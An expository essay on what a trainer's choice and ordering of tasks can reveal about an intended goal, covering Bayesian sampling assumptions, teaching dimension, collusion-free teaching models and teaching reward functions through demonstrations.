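# What a Trainer's Choice of Curriculum Reveals About the Goal Being Taught

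## What can a curriculum tell a learner beyond the tasks in it?

A curriculum is the set of tasks a trainer selects for a learner and the order in which the learner meets them. The learner may be a child, a dog or a neural network. On each task the learner receives a training signal, which can be a reward, a correct label or a demonstration to copy. The trainer's intended goal is what the learner should do or pursue once training is over.

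Most research on curricula is about speed. *Curriculum Learning for Reinforcement Learning Domains* (Narvekar, Peng and colleagues, 2020) surveys work on agents that learn from rewards by trial and error. It reports that starting with small, simple tasks and gradually raising the difficulty can speed up learning and improve final performance. The choice of tasks may also tell the learner something about the goal. Trainers usually have reasons for the tasks they set, and a learner that inferred those reasons might find out more about the intended goal than the training signals alone reveal, though a wrong guess could mislead it.

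Information beyond the tasks themselves would be useful because training signals never fully determine the goal. Suppose a household robot earns a reward each time it carries a red mug from the table to the sink. The rewards fit "put mugs in the sink", "put red things in the sink" and "clear the table" equally well. A task with a blue mug rules out "put red things in the sink", but other candidates remain. For any finite list of tasks, someone can construct a goal that fits every task so far but differs from the intended goal on the next one. When a capable learner adopts such a goal and pursues it in new situations, AI researchers call it goal misgeneralization.

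In learning theory, a learner's version space is the set of hypotheses consistent with everything the learner has seen. The content of a task (what happened in it and which signal followed) eliminates hypotheses from that set. The learner can also use as evidence the trainer's selection of this task when others were available, and the task's place in the order. This further evidence seldom eliminates hypotheses, but it shifts the learner's belief among those that remain.

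### Three numbers and where they came from

The standard way to describe such shifts is Bayesian updating. The learner starts with a degree of belief in each hypothesis, multiplies it by the likelihood (how probable the new observation would be if that hypothesis were true), and rescales the results so that they add up to one. The likelihood depends on an assumption about where the examples come from, which Bonawitz, Shafto and colleagues (2011) call the "sampling assumption" in their study of how preschoolers learn from demonstrations.

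Tenenbaum's *Rules and Similarity in Concept Learning* introduces a game in which a short computer program accepts some of the whole numbers up to 100 and rejects the rest. The learner sees a few of the accepted numbers and has to guess the others. If the examples are 2, 8 and 64, the program might accept all even numbers up to 100, or only the powers of two from 2 to 64.

If somebody drew the three numbers at random and then ran the program on each, the rule would have no influence on which numbers came up. Psychologists call this weak sampling. Every rule that accepts all three numbers would make the observation equally probable, so a learner that considered the two rules equally plausible beforehand would still do so. Another dozen powers of two drawn the same way would not change that.

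Under strong sampling, the numbers are random draws from the set that the program accepts. Each number in the set has a one in 50 chance of coming up on each draw if the rule is "even numbers", and a one in six chance if the rule is "powers of two". Over three draws, the odds in favour of the smaller set are (50/6)<sup>3</sup>, or about 579 to 1, because three random even numbers will all be powers of two only about once in 579 tries. Tenenbaum calls this the size principle. A rule with |h| members gives n consistent examples a likelihood of 1/|h|<sup>n</sup>, so the smaller rule's advantage grows exponentially, from about 8 to 1 after one example to 69 to 1 after two.

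| Rule that fits 2, 8 and 64 | Members | Likelihood, weak sampling | Likelihood, strong sampling |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| All numbers up to 100 | 100 | 1 | 1 in 1,000,000 |
| Even numbers | 50 | 1 | 1 in 125,000 |
| Powers of two | 6 | 1 | 1 in 216 |
| Powers of two except 4 and 32 | 4 | 1 | 1 in 64 |

A trainer's choice of tasks is evidence about the goal only when combined with some idea of which goals a trainer is likely to have. The size principle alone would favor the rule in the last row of the table, which leaves out 4 and 32, over the powers of two by more than 3 to 1. It would favor the bare set {2, 8, 64} even more strongly. The learner resists these rules because of its prior belief that nobody writes programs like that. As Tenenbaum points out, the data do not logically imply the powers of two.

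A helpful teacher, the third possible source, chooses examples with an eye to what the learner will conclude from them. Somebody teaching "even numbers" would notice that 2, 8 and 64 look like powers of two and would show 6, 38 and 90 instead. A learner that expects this kind of teacher therefore has even less reason to believe in "even numbers" than strong sampling gave it. (The formal model of such a teacher, in which each party reasons about the other, takes some building.)

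*Learning from others*, by Shafto, Goodman and Frank, gives a similar example with a machine instead of numbers. Bob presses both buttons on a box and a light comes on. The same event supports different conclusions depending on what an observer knows about Bob. The physical evidence alone is equally compatible with button A turning on the light, button B turning it on, or both being necessary. If Bob knows how the box works and simply wants light, the best guess is that both are necessary, because he would then have had to press both. If Bob is showing an onlooker how the box works, that explanation becomes almost certain, because a teacher whose box needed only A would have pressed only A.

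A literal learner uses the content of each example and ignores why the trainer chose it. It assumes weak sampling, in which the concept doesn't affect which examples appear. A pedagogical learner assumes that the trainer chose the examples to help it. Strong sampling is an intermediate assumption, in which the concept affects which examples appear but nobody chooses them to be informative.

People do not behave like literal learners, at least in the laboratory. Tenenbaum told eight subjects that they would see random positive examples. After seeing the numbers 16, 8, 2 and 64, they accepted nearly all the powers of two and rejected nearly everything else. Across all trials, his Bayesian model with the size principle accounted for 91 percent of the variance in their judgments, compared with 74 percent for a model that checks only for consistency. The sample was small, and the experiment did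 not vary where the examples came from.

Other experiments have varied who chooses the examples. In a design by Xu and Tenenbaum, everyone ends up with the same three examples of a new word, all from one narrow category. Either a knowledgeable teacher picks them or the participants find two of them by guessing. Lewis and Frank, in *Understanding the Effect of Social Context on Learning*, repeated the adult experiment five times. In all five, participants interpreted the word more narrowly when the teacher chose the examples, though the difference was statistically significant in only two. Pooled with the original data, the standardized effect was 0.53, about a third of the 1.49 in the first adult study, which had 14 participants. In the last and largest replication, which fixed its sample size in advance and kept 347 participants, the effect was 0.71.

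The effect is real and moderate in size. It also extends beyond single words. In *Sampling Assumptions Affect Use of Indirect Negative Evidence in Language Learning*, adults treated the absence of a sentence type as evidence against it only when the way the sentences were produced justified that inference. But Fernbach (2006), in *Sampling Assumptions and the Size Principle in Property Induction*, found that people followed the size principle more often when the instructions spelled out strong sampling, and even then inconsistently.

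### What the place in the order adds

For an ordinary Bayesian learner with a fixed assumption about how examples are chosen, the order of the examples carries no information. The learner multiplies their likelihoods, and the product is the same in any order, so 64, 8, 2 yields the same 579 to 1 ratio as 2, 8, 64. *Sequential Cooperative Bayesian Inference* (Wang, Wang and Shafto, 2020) describes a model in which order can matter. Before each example, the teacher works out what would help given the learner's current beliefs, and the learner knows this and follows the same calculation. The likelihood of an example then depends on the ones before it, so the same examples in another order can lead to different beliefs.

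The number game illustrates why. After seeing 2 and 8, a learner might well suspect "even numbers below ten". If the teacher then shows 64, it looks like a correction. But 64 would be an odd choice for a teacher who meant all even numbers, since 38 would correct the mistake just as well without suggesting powers of two. If 64 had come first, it would not have looked like a correction, because the learner would not yet have made the mistake.

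The experiment in *Pedagogical learning* (2017) suggests that human teachers convey information through where they place examples. Participants taught rules about strings of characters by writing out examples, and they tended to put related ones together. For a zip-code rule, they might write 12345 as a string that fits, followed immediately by 1234 as one that does not. The same two strings could appear anywhere in the list, but placing them side by side lets the reader see at once that length is what matters.

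Much of the order in a curriculum depends more on the learner than on the goal. According to *A Theory of Understanding* (2026), a mathematical account of teaching, an explanation that is very informative to a prepared learner may be useless to a novice, so a sensible sequence respects prerequisites. Automatic methods for building machine curricula similarly use task difficulty, estimates of the learner's competence and learning progress, among other quantities, according to *Curriculum-Guided Acquisition of Hierarchical Task Knowledge from LLM-Generated Experience* (2026). A learner that tried to infer the goal from such an ordering would mostly learn which tasks are harder than others.

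The last position in a curriculum is an exception. Narvekar and colleagues define a curriculum as a graph whose arrows show what to train on before what, and in which all paths end at a single point. When the graph is made up of whole tasks, that point is the target task. A learner that knew it was in such a curriculum, and knew which task was last, would know what the training was for. But a learner in the middle of training generally knows neither.

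### Why is this task here?

Sampling assumptions describe how examples arise. A trainer's reasons for including a task vary more than these assumptions do, and what a learner can conclude from the task depends on which reason applied.

A trainer's simplest reason for including a task is that it is a sample of the goal. Narvekar and colleagues call a curriculum "single-task" when all the experience in it comes from the target task, so the trainer only arranges practice on that task. The learner can then take rewards at face value. If the samples are also representative, it can reason as under strong sampling and infer that a kind of situation that never comes up in a long run of tasks is probably not part of the job.

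A task can also be a stepping stone. Quick Chess, a series of games that leads children up to full chess, begins on a five-by-five board with only pawns. The child learns how pawns move, capture and get promoted. The second game introduces the king and the objective of keeping it alive. A learner that treated the first game as a sample of the goal would conclude that chess is about promoting pawns, and by the size principle it would become more confident with every game it played. *How can reward be unnecessary as a ground-truth signal about alignment?*, a short online comment, gives the example of a trainer who rewards a dog for lifting its front paws slightly. The trainer doesn't value slightly lifted paws, but rewarding them helps the dog learn to stand on its hind legs. A learner can infer from a stepping stone that the skill is useful for something later, but not that the trainer wants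 the behaviour for its own sake.

Some tasks are there as tests, because a trainer can't observe a learner's skill directly and has to judge it from behaviour. The main objective of *PACE* (2026), a system that helps select practice scenarios for trainee 9-1-1 call-takers, is competence at the end of training. A second objective is to keep the trainer's estimate of each skill accurate, since bad estimates lead to badly chosen scenarios. *An Overview of Machine Teaching* (Zhu, Singla and colleagues, 2018) describes a teacher who alternates between teaching items and probes, which ask the student for a prediction to find out how the student learns. Tests are therefore evidence of what the trainer is unsure about. If a trainee keeps getting calls about chemical spills, the most likely explanation may be that the trainer doesn't know whether the trainee can handle them, and the share of such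 calls in the course is a poor guide to their share in the job.

Finally, a task may be in the curriculum because it was easy to produce or already available. Zhu and colleagues include this in their definition of the teaching problem, in which the teacher weighs how far the student ends up from the target against the cost of the teaching items, and often has to choose from a limited pool. One of their examples is a geologist who teaches students to classify rocks by showing them well-chosen samples. If all the samples came from one quarry, they might share a colour unrelated to their classification. This would be a curriculum artifact, which is a pattern in the selection or order of tasks that the trainer did not intend as a message.

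Even a slight suspicion of this kind weakens the inference from selection a good deal. A backgammon doubling cube is marked 2, 4, 8, 16, 32 and 64. A teacher of "even numbers" who rolled one to choose examples would always produce powers of two, so a learner that knew about the cube could not use 2, 8 and 64 to tell the two rules apart. Suppose the learner thinks there is a 1 percent chance that all the examples come from the cube, whichever rule is true, and otherwise assumes strong sampling. The odds for "powers of two" fall from 579 to 1 to about 85 to 1. At 10 percent they are about 10 to 1. More examples hardly help, because they would all come from the same cube. With a 1 percent suspicion, the odds can never pass 100 to 1, however many powers of two the learner sees.

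### Learners that reason and learners that training only changes

All of this assumes that the learner has beliefs about its trainer, and most artificial learners have had none. Zhu and colleagues wrote in 2018 that in the vast majority of teaching settings, the student does not anticipate being taught and simply applies its learning algorithm to whatever data it gets.

A neural network's training algorithm adjusts its numerical weights after each batch of experience. The essay *Reward is not the optimization target* argues that reward "chisels cognitive grooves into an agent" rather than telling it what is good. Rewarding a system for picking up trash strengthens whatever internal routines led it to recognize trash, seek it out and put it away, but the system may not end up caring about tidiness, or about anything. The choice and order of tasks can still affect such a learner, because different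 tasks cause different updates, and a network that trains on hard tasks first may end up in a different state from one that trains on them last. Neither effect involves any inference about why the trainer chose those tasks or that order.

By contrast, De Font-Reaulx (2026) argues in *Evidentialism about Reward* that for humans and other animals, a biological reward signal is evidence about an underlying value that the mind is trying to estimate, much as the signal from the retina is evidence about how far away an object is. An agent that treats reward as evidence can discount a reward it knows is artificial, as people discount an optical illusion. It can therefore use information about where its training signal comes from and, by the same logic, where its tasks come from.

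In principle, an experimenter could tell the two kinds of learner apart fairly cleanly by keeping the tasks, their order and the training signals fixed and changing only what the learner believes about who chose them and why. A learner that reasons about its trainer may then come to a different conclusion, as Lewis and Frank's participants did, while one that is only changed by training will receive the same updates and end up in the same state.

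Language models complicate the division because one model can be both kinds of learner. Updates shape the model, and if it can reason about its own situation, it may also think during training about what the training is for. *Clarifying the role of the behavioral selection model*, a follow-up to an earlier proposal for predicting AI systems' motivations from what training selects for, stresses that different motivations can produce the same behaviour in training but different behaviour once the system is in use. It also acknowledges that the proposal leaves out the effect of an AI's own reflection and deliberation, which "might be the dominant cause of AI motivations".

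## How few examples does a teacher need to pin down a concept?

Even a literal learner can benefit from a teacher who chooses examples well. Learning theorists study this in a simplified setting. A concept is a rule that labels every possible example yes or no, and a concept class is the set of concepts the learner considers possible. The teacher knows which concept is correct and shows the learner examples with their correct labels. The learner rules out every concept that doesn't match all of those labels.

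A teaching set is a set of labelled examples that leaves only the correct concept. Some concepts take more examples than others, so theorists judge a class by its hardest case. The teaching dimension is the size of the smallest teaching set for the hardest concept in the class:

TD(C) = max<sub>c in C</sub> min { |T| : T is a teaching set for c }

Goldman and Kearns (1992), in *On the Complexity of Teaching*, developed this measure, and Shinohara and Miyano (1991) arrived at it independently.

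Suppose the only candidates in the number game are the four rules tabulated earlier. To teach "powers of two", the teacher can show that the program accepts 4, which eliminates the rule that leaves out 4 and 32, and that it rejects 6, which eliminates "even numbers" and "all numbers". Only "powers of two" remains, whereas three random powers of two only made it very likely. None of the four rules takes more than two examples, so the teaching dimension is 2. Two examples are enough for certainty because there are so few candidates. If the class contained every possible set of numbers up to 100, the teacher would have to show whether the program accepts each of the 100 numbers, because any number left out could be in the set or not.

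The usual illustration is a threshold on a line. A sensor gives readings between 0 and 1, everything above some cutoff counts as too hot, and a learner has to find the cutoff to within 0.001. Zhu and colleagues compare three ways to find it. If the learner gets n random readings, they lie about 1/n apart on average, so it needs on the order of 1,000. A learner that can choose which readings to ask about can halve the remaining interval each time and needs about 10. A teacher who knows the cutoff needs only two, one just below it and one just above, and two are still enough to find it to within a millionth.

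Picking out one of a thousand possible cutoffs takes about ten bits, and each answer in the halving search supplies at most one. The teacher's pair always has the same two labels, a "no" and a "yes", so the information is in where the teacher placed the examples. Even a literal learner gets this information, because the labels eliminate every cutoff outside the gap between the two examples. But according to *Teaching and compressing for low VC-dimension* (Moran, Shpilka and colleagues, 2015), no finite teaching set exists if the cutoff can be any rational number and the learner has to identify it exactly, since other rational numbers always fit into the gap.

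A teacher who knows how a learner chooses between possible answers can use examples that don't rule out the wrong ones. Zhu and colleagues explain that two points are enough to teach a support vector machine (a standard classification algorithm) a flat boundary in any number of dimensions. Countless other boundaries would separate the two points, but this algorithm always picks the one midway between them. Sometimes the teacher even has to give a wrong answer, because some regression methods pull their estimates towards zero. To teach such a learner that y is twice x with one example at x = 1, the teacher might have to say that y is 3, so that the estimate shrinks to 2.

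### When the learner knows that someone is teaching it

Suppose a child is allergic to at most one of 100 foods, and a parent is briefing a babysitter. There are 101 possibilities, one for each food plus no allergy. If the child is allergic to peanuts, that one example is enough. If the child has no allergy, a babysitter who is a literal learner has to be told that each of the 100 foods is safe, because after 99 the child could still be allergic to the last.

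The teaching dimension is therefore 100, the highest possible for a class of 101 concepts. Only the concept that the child has no allergy requires that many examples. If the babysitter already knew that the child had some allergy, one example would always be enough. Goldman and Kearns proved that every class with the highest possible teaching dimension contains one concept whose removal lowers the teaching dimension to 1.

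A babysitter who knows that the parent is trying to be brief needs far fewer examples. In Balbach's 2008 model, the learner assumes that the teacher uses a smallest possible teaching set, and rules out any concept that would have taken fewer examples than it has already seen. After hearing that milk and eggs are fine, this babysitter would conclude that there is no allergy, because one example would have been enough for any allergy. In *Models of Cooperative Teaching and Learning*, Zilles, Lange and colleagues (2011) reduce this to one example. A cooperative parent would have named the allergy if there was one, so "milk is fine" is enough on its own, and the other 99 negative examples are unnecessary.

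Zilles and colleagues turn this idea into a number, the recursive teaching dimension. They find the concepts with the smallest teaching sets, record the size of those sets, and remove those concepts from the class. Some of the remaining concepts may now need fewer examples, because there are fewer alternatives to rule out. They repeat this until the class is empty, and the recursive teaching dimension is the largest size recorded. In the babysitter's case, the first round removes the 100 allergies, which need one example each. Only "no allergy" remains, and it needs no examples, so the recursive teaching dimension is 1. The learner picks the concept that was removed last among those that fit the examples. If the teacher had meant a concept removed earlier, the examples would have ruled this one out.

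In an example from the same paper, the learner reasons from what the teacher varied. The rule fixes some of the digits in a four-digit binary string, and the teacher shows that 0100 and 0111 both satisfy it. Most people would presumably guess that the first digit must be 0 and the second must be 1. The examples also fit the rule "the first digit is 0", but a helpful teacher of that rule would have varied the second digit. With this reasoning, two examples are enough for strings of any length. For a literal learner, the teaching dimension of the class is 2<sup>m</sup> for strings of m digits, which is 16 for four digits and 1,024 for ten.

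All of these reductions in examples depend on the teacher. If the parent said milk was fine and then had to answer the phone, the cooperative babysitter would be confident but might be wrong, while the literal one would know that 99 foods were still in question.

### Codes that look like lessons

If the learner may draw conclusions from the teacher's choice of examples, the two could also cheat by agreeing on a code in advance. The parent and the babysitter might number the foods and agree that "food 7 is fine" means an allergy to food 8. The parent would say only true things, and one example would always be enough, but it would not be evidence of the allergy in any ordinary sense. Theorists call this collusion. If a theory of teaching allowed it, the number of examples needed would be unrelated to how hard a concept is to teach. Goldman and Kearns prevented it by requiring that the examples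 work for every learner that draws only conclusions consistent with them. Their rule also excludes the babysitter's reasonable inference from "milk is fine".

Goldman and Mathias proposed a more permissive criterion in 1996, and most later models follow it. The teacher's examples must be true of the concept, and once they have led the learner to it, further true examples must not change the learner's mind. The food code fails this test. Suppose the parent says that food 7 is fine, meaning the child is allergic to food 8, and someone adds that food 20 is fine too. Both statements are true, but the babysitter can no longer tell whether the allergy is to food 8 or food 21. The cooperative inference passes because, if the child has no allergy, people can only truthfully add that another food is fine, which doesn't change the babysitter's conclusion.

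Under this criterion, a learner can therefore draw conclusions from the absence of an example that would have contradicted its guess, as the babysitter does, but not from the absence of one that would have agreed with it, because adding an example that agrees must not change the guess.

Sensible reasoning can also violate the criterion. For example, a learner might assume strong sampling, consider only "even numbers" and "powers of two", and start with odds of 20 to 1 in favour of "even numbers". After seeing a 2, it still favours "even numbers" by 2.4 to 1. If 8 and 64 follow, it switches to "powers of two" at odds of about 29 to 1, although 8 and 64 are also even. Using the single 2 to teach this learner "even numbers" would therefore violate the criterion. Using a 6 instead would satisfy it, because 6 is not a power of two and permanently rules out that concept.

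Two concepts clash if each fits the examples that the teacher would use for the other. Under the food code, allergies to foods 8 and 21 clash, because a child with either allergy can eat both food 7 and food 20. *Optimal Collusion-Free Teaching* (Kirkpatrick, Simon and Zilles, 2019) shows that a teacher meets the criterion exactly when no two concepts in the class clash. Such a teacher is called a no-clash teacher, and the no-clash teaching dimension is the smallest number of examples with which one can teach the hardest concept in the class.

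No teacher who meets the criterion can do better, because every such teacher must avoid clashes. If two concepts clashed, the examples for both, shown together, would be true of both concepts. The learner would then have to stick with the first concept and also with the second, which is impossible.

Conversely, if no concepts clash, the learner can look for a concept that fits every example it has seen and whose own teaching examples are all among them. At most one concept can meet both conditions, so extra true examples can't mislead the learner. The no-clash dimension is therefore the smallest of any model that meets the criterion, at least when the teacher gives the examples as a set.

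Kirkpatrick and colleagues illustrate the gain with four items in a ring. Suppose a café opens for two consecutive seasons each year. A literal learner has to hear about both seasons. The recursive method doesn't help, because all four concepts are equally hard and each needs two examples in the first round. A no-clash teacher names only the first season, and the learner takes "open in spring" to mean spring and summer, a conclusion that no further true fact about the café would change.

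But "open in spring" fits a café that opens in winter just as well. The learner gets the answer right only because it knows that the teacher names the opening season. Naming the closing season would have worked equally well, and a learner that expected the closing season would conclude that the café opens in winter.

A similar convention can convey facts that have nothing to do with each other. Suppose the teacher wants to tell the learner whether a door is locked and whether an oven is on, and may mention only one of them:

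| State of the house | What the teacher mentions |
| --- | --- |
| Door unlocked, oven off | The door is unlocked |
| Door unlocked, oven on | The oven is on |
| Door locked, oven on | The door is locked |
| Door locked, oven off | The oven is off |

No two rows clash, so the scheme meets the Goldman–Mathias criterion. Yet a learner told that the oven is on concludes that the door is unlocked. With five such pairs, five examples convey the answers to ten unrelated questions. This is a code by any ordinary standard, which suggests that the criterion is better at testing whether a lesson still works when the learner gets extra information than at detecting collusion. Kirkpatrick and colleagues write that there is no general definition of collusion.

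Zilles and colleagues suggest a different standard. In their models, the teacher and the learner don't agree on any ordering of concepts or examples. Each knows only a general assumption about how the other cooperates, and this assumption is the same for every class. The babysitter example meets this standard because anyone who expects a parent to be helpful could work out the inference alone. The table above does not, because there is no reason to prefer it to its mirror image.

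### Teaching compared with learning from random examples

The number of random examples a learner needs depends on the Vapnik-Chervonenkis (VC) dimension of the concept class. A class shatters a set of examples if it contains a concept for every possible pattern of answers to them, and its VC dimension is the size of the largest set it shatters. Thresholds shatter any single reading, since it can fall on either side of the cutoff. They can't shatter two different readings, since no cutoff makes the lower one too hot and the higher one acceptable, so their VC dimension is 1. Learning a class of VC dimension d with an error rate of ε takes on the order of d/ε random examples.

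The teaching dimension can be far above or far below the VC dimension. The allergy class has a VC dimension of 1, because no child in it has two allergies, and a teaching dimension of 100. Goldman and Kearns also constructed classes with the opposite pattern. In one such class of 1,024 concepts, each concept has a signature example that it alone accepts, and its answers on the same ten other examples give its number in binary. Those answers cover every possible pattern, so the VC dimension is 10, but the teaching dimension is 1 because a teacher only has to show the signature example.

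| Concept class | VC dimension | Teaching dimension | Recursive | No-clash |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Cutoff on a row of 1,000 points | 1 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| At most one allergy among 100 foods | 1 | 100 | 1 | 1 |
| 1,024 concepts with signatures | 10 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Café open for two consecutive seasons | 2 | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| Five lamps in a ring (Warmuth's class) | 2 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Any answers to ten unrelated questions | 10 | 10 | 10 | 5 |

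Five lamps in a ring show that even the recursive dimension can exceed the VC dimension. Two neighbouring lamps are on, and the lamp opposite them may be on as well, which makes ten possible patterns. Whichever two lamps the teacher reveals, at least two patterns still fit, so every pattern takes three examples. A no-clash teacher needs only two. If two lamps are on, the teacher reveals both. If three are on, the teacher reveals the isolated one and whichever of the two neighbours comes first clockwise.

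We don't know how much larger the recursive teaching dimension can be than the VC dimension. Moran and colleagues cite classes in which it is at least one and a half times as large. Hu and colleagues proved in 2017 that it never exceeds a constant times the square of the VC dimension. Simon and Telle (2026), in *Matching-based Parameters in Machine Teaching*, report that this is still the best known bound and that it is a big open problem whether a linear one holds.

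Nobody has found a class whose no-clash dimension exceeds its VC dimension. If none exists, a teacher who meets the Goldman–Mathias criterion never needs more examples than the VC dimension. *On Collusion-Free Teaching in Planar Graphs* (Khazaliya and Kuske, 2026) still listed the question as open in October 2026, but settled it for one family of classes, in which the learner has to identify a point in a network from facts about which points are connected to it. If the network can be drawn without crossing lines, two examples are always enough. The previous bound was five (Bhore, Khazaliya and Mc Inerney, 2026, *Non-Clashing Teaching in Graphs*).

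*The No-Clash Teaching Dimension is Bounded by VC Dimension* (Liu and Li, 2026) offers a proof for all finite classes, but the proof fails because it relies on a false lemma. The lemma implies that in any class of VC dimension d, some set of d labelled examples fits exactly one concept. The lamps are a counterexample, since their VC dimension is 2 and any two labelled examples that fit one pattern also fit another. The theorem may still be true.

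The comparison with the VC dimension is already settled under a different definition of fair teaching. Simon and Telle describe a model that drops the Goldman–Mathias criterion and requires, among other things, that the teacher's examples for one concept never include all the examples for another. Teaching in this model never takes more examples than the VC dimension. Whether good teaching always stays within that bound therefore depends partly on which tricks one counts as cheating.

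Sample compression is a related problem in which one person keeps a few examples from a labelled set, and a partner has to recover all the labels from those few. It resembles teaching with a fixed pool of examples. If the labels record whether points lie inside some interval, keeping the leftmost and rightmost points inside it is enough. For classes in general, the best known guarantee that depended only on the VC dimension d used to grow exponentially with d. In November 2026, *Near-Quadratic Sample Compression for All VC Classes* (Cai, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) proved that d<sup>2</sup> examples are enough, up to logarithmic factors. An AI system at Google found the proof autonomously.

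In the new scheme, the two partners agree in advance on an arbitrary ordering of the concepts. They use most of the examples they keep without their labels, only to pick concepts from that ordering. This would raise the question of collusion in teaching, but it is fair in compression because the goal is to store the labels, not to persuade anyone that they are correct.

### How much the order could convey

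So far, the teacher has presented all the examples at once. A curriculum is a sequence, so its order can also carry information. Ten distinct tasks can come in 10! = 3,628,800 orders, so the order alone could carry log<sub>2</sub>(10!), or about 21.8 bits, enough to single out one of more than three million concepts. The yes-or-no answers to the ten tasks carry at most 10 bits. For 100 tasks, the order could carry about 525 bits.

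These figures are upper limits, and a sensible trainer rarely has that much freedom. If the ten tasks fall into five levels of difficulty with two tasks each, and the trainer has to go from easy to hard, only 32 orders are possible, so the choice of order can convey at most 5 bits. A learner also can't use this information unless it knows how to interpret the order.

Goldman and Mathias's criterion is awkward to extend to sequences. One option is to require that extra true examples never change the learner's answer, wherever they appear and even if they repeat earlier ones. Then order can't convey anything. Suppose "A, then B" meant one concept and "B, then A" meant another, with both examples true of both concepts. The sequence "A, B, A" contains both sequences, so the learner would have to give two answers at once. Another option is to allow extra examples only at the end. Then every code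 passes, because the learner can decode the first ten tasks and ignore the rest.

Some sequential models take a middle course, in which the learner keeps its current guess until an example contradicts it. An example that agrees with the guess has no effect, wherever it appears in the sequence. An example that corrects a mistake can convey more than its content, because the learner's next guess may depend on its previous one. Researchers have designed learners of this kind for which the number of examples grows only linearly with the VC dimension, which improves on the quadratic guarantee for recursive teaching. But they construct the learner's rule for choosing its next guess separately for each class, so the teacher and learner must share that rule beforehand.

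Zilles and colleagues' standard for sets seems more useful here. Reading the order is inference if a learner that has never communicated with the trainer could work out what the order means from the tasks and a general idea of why trainers order tasks. It is collusion if the learner needs a prearranged code. One practical check is to renumber the tasks, which would break a code based on task numbers but not an inference from the tasks' content.

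An order can convey a lot and still pass this check. Zhu and colleagues mention that perceptrons, a simple type of neural network, have much better guarantees on learning speed if examples far from the boundary come before examples close to it. A trainer might follow that rule only for speed. Suppose a learner knows the trainer is following it and receives four sensor readings in this order: 0.9 is too hot, 0.2 is fine, 0.7 is too hot, 0.5 is fine. The labels alone put the cutoff between 0.5 and 0.7, but the cutoff has to be below 0.55 for each reading to be closer to it than the one before. If the same readings came in the order 0.2, 0.9, 0.5, 0.7, the cutoff would have to be above 0.6.

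The learner only needs to be right about how the trainer sorted the readings, and doesn't need a codebook. If the trainer had shuffled them and the true cutoff was 0.58, the learner would have ruled out the right answer under either order, while a literal learner would have kept it.

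## Which tasks best reveal a reward function?

The concepts in the previous section only sorted examples into yes and no. A goal must also settle trade-offs, such as how much delay is worth accepting to avoid some damage. Researchers therefore usually represent a goal as a reward function, which scores each situation an agent can be in, and assume the agent tries to get the highest total score. In inverse reinforcement learning, a teacher demonstrates good behaviour and the learner infers which reward function would explain it.

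Suppose a walker on the way home can either cross one grass tile or take a paved detour of k extra steps. The walker loses 1 point for each extra step, and the learner is trying to infer the penalty for stepping on grass. If the walker takes the detour when k is 3, the penalty is at least 3. If the walker crosses the grass when k is 5, the penalty is at most 5. A task with k = 50 reveals almost nothing, because nearly any walker would cross, which shows only that the penalty is at most 50.

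The same reasoning works with any number of considerations. The learner describes each route by its features φ (here, the number of extra paved steps and of grass tiles) and assumes that the reward is a weighted sum of them, w · φ. When the teacher takes route A although route B was available, A must score at least as well:

w · (φ(A) − φ(B)) ≥ 0

Each possible set of weights is a point in a space with one dimension per feature. The inequality from each demonstrated choice rules out the half of that space on one side of a flat boundary through the origin. For the walker, the detour at k = 3 means 3w<sub>paved</sub> ≥ w<sub>grass</sub>, and the crossing at k = 5 means w<sub>grass</sub> ≥ 5w<sub>paved</sub>. If w<sub>paved</sub> is −1, w<sub>grass</sub> must be between −5 and −3.

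### Goals that produce the same behaviour

If the learner didn't know that the penalty for a paved step is 1, it could learn only the ratio of the two weights. A walker who disliked both grass and walking twice as much would take the same routes. A walker who cared about nothing would also fit the observed routes, since every route would be equally good to them.

In *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (2022), Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues worked out exactly which changes to a reward function leave the best behaviour the same. One such change is potential shaping. Suppose the walker also gains a point for every step closer to home and loses one for every step further away. These extra points add up to the same total on every route home from the same starting point, so the best route doesn't change.

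More demonstrations can't remove this kind of ambiguity. *Machine Teaching for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Brown and Niekum, 2018) therefore aims only to teach the behavioural equivalence class, the set of all weights that make the teacher's behaviour optimal. That is enough as long as the learner stays in the same surroundings. Penalties of 3.5 and 4.5 lead to the same walks in a park where every detour takes 3 or 5 steps, but to different walks in a park with a 4-step detour.

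The ambiguity gets worse if actions can have different consequences in the new surroundings. Suppose a plank over a stream tips half the people who cross it into the water. A walker's choices reveal only the average loss from crossing, say 6 points. The walker might lose 12 points by falling in and none by staying dry, or might hate planks and lose 6 either way. On a sturdier plank that tips in one person in ten, the average losses would be 1.2 and 6, so the first kind of walker would cross rather than take a 4-step detour and the second would not. Skalse and colleagues prove that when rewards depend on outcomes in this way, the learner's data can place no constraint on the value of any action whose consequences have changed.

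The layout of an environment can also hide part of the goal. If every patch of grass in a park has mud beside it, so that any short cut crosses both, the learner can work out only the combined penalty, however many walks it sees. A second park with grass but no mud would let it work out each penalty separately. Larian, Lin and colleagues (2026) prove more generally, in *Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning*, that even unlimited feedback from one environment can fail to rule out wrong rewards that a second environment would eliminate.

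### Finding the best demonstrations

As with the sensor cutoff in the previous section, a teacher who knows that the grass penalty is 4.2 needs only two tasks to show roughly what it is. If the direct route crosses one grass tile, detours of 4 and 5 steps show that the penalty is between 4 and 5. With ten grass tiles on the route, detours of 41 and 43 steps narrow the range to between 4.1 and 4.3.

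A learner that doesn't know the penalty but can choose the tasks could halve the range of possible penalties with each task. *Repeated Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Amin, Jiang and Singh, 2017) extends this to a reward with a separate unknown value for every location. In its tasks, a person at any location can either stay or leave for a reference point, and the learner sets a bonus for staying. One demonstration shows the person's choice at every location, so the learner can halve the range for every location at once. The number of tasks needed grows only with log(1/ε), where ε is the error the learner will tolerate.

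If somebody else chooses the tasks, there is no such guarantee, because they could keep repeating one task, which would teach the learner nothing new after the first time. Amin and colleagues can still limit the number of tasks on which the learner makes a serious mistake to the order of d<sup>2</sup> log(d/ε), where d is the number of unknown values, because the person responds to each mistake with a demonstration that narrows the possibilities.

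With several features, there are usually too many combinations of demonstrations to check them all. Cakmak and Lopes (2012), in *Algorithmic and Human Teaching of Sequential Decision Tasks*, build the set one demonstration at a time:

1. Draw a large number of random weight vectors to stand for the possible goals.
2. For each place where a demonstration could start, work out the teacher's best route and count how many of the vectors are consistent with it.
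3. Show the demonstration that leaves the fewest vectors.
4. Repeat until few enough remain.

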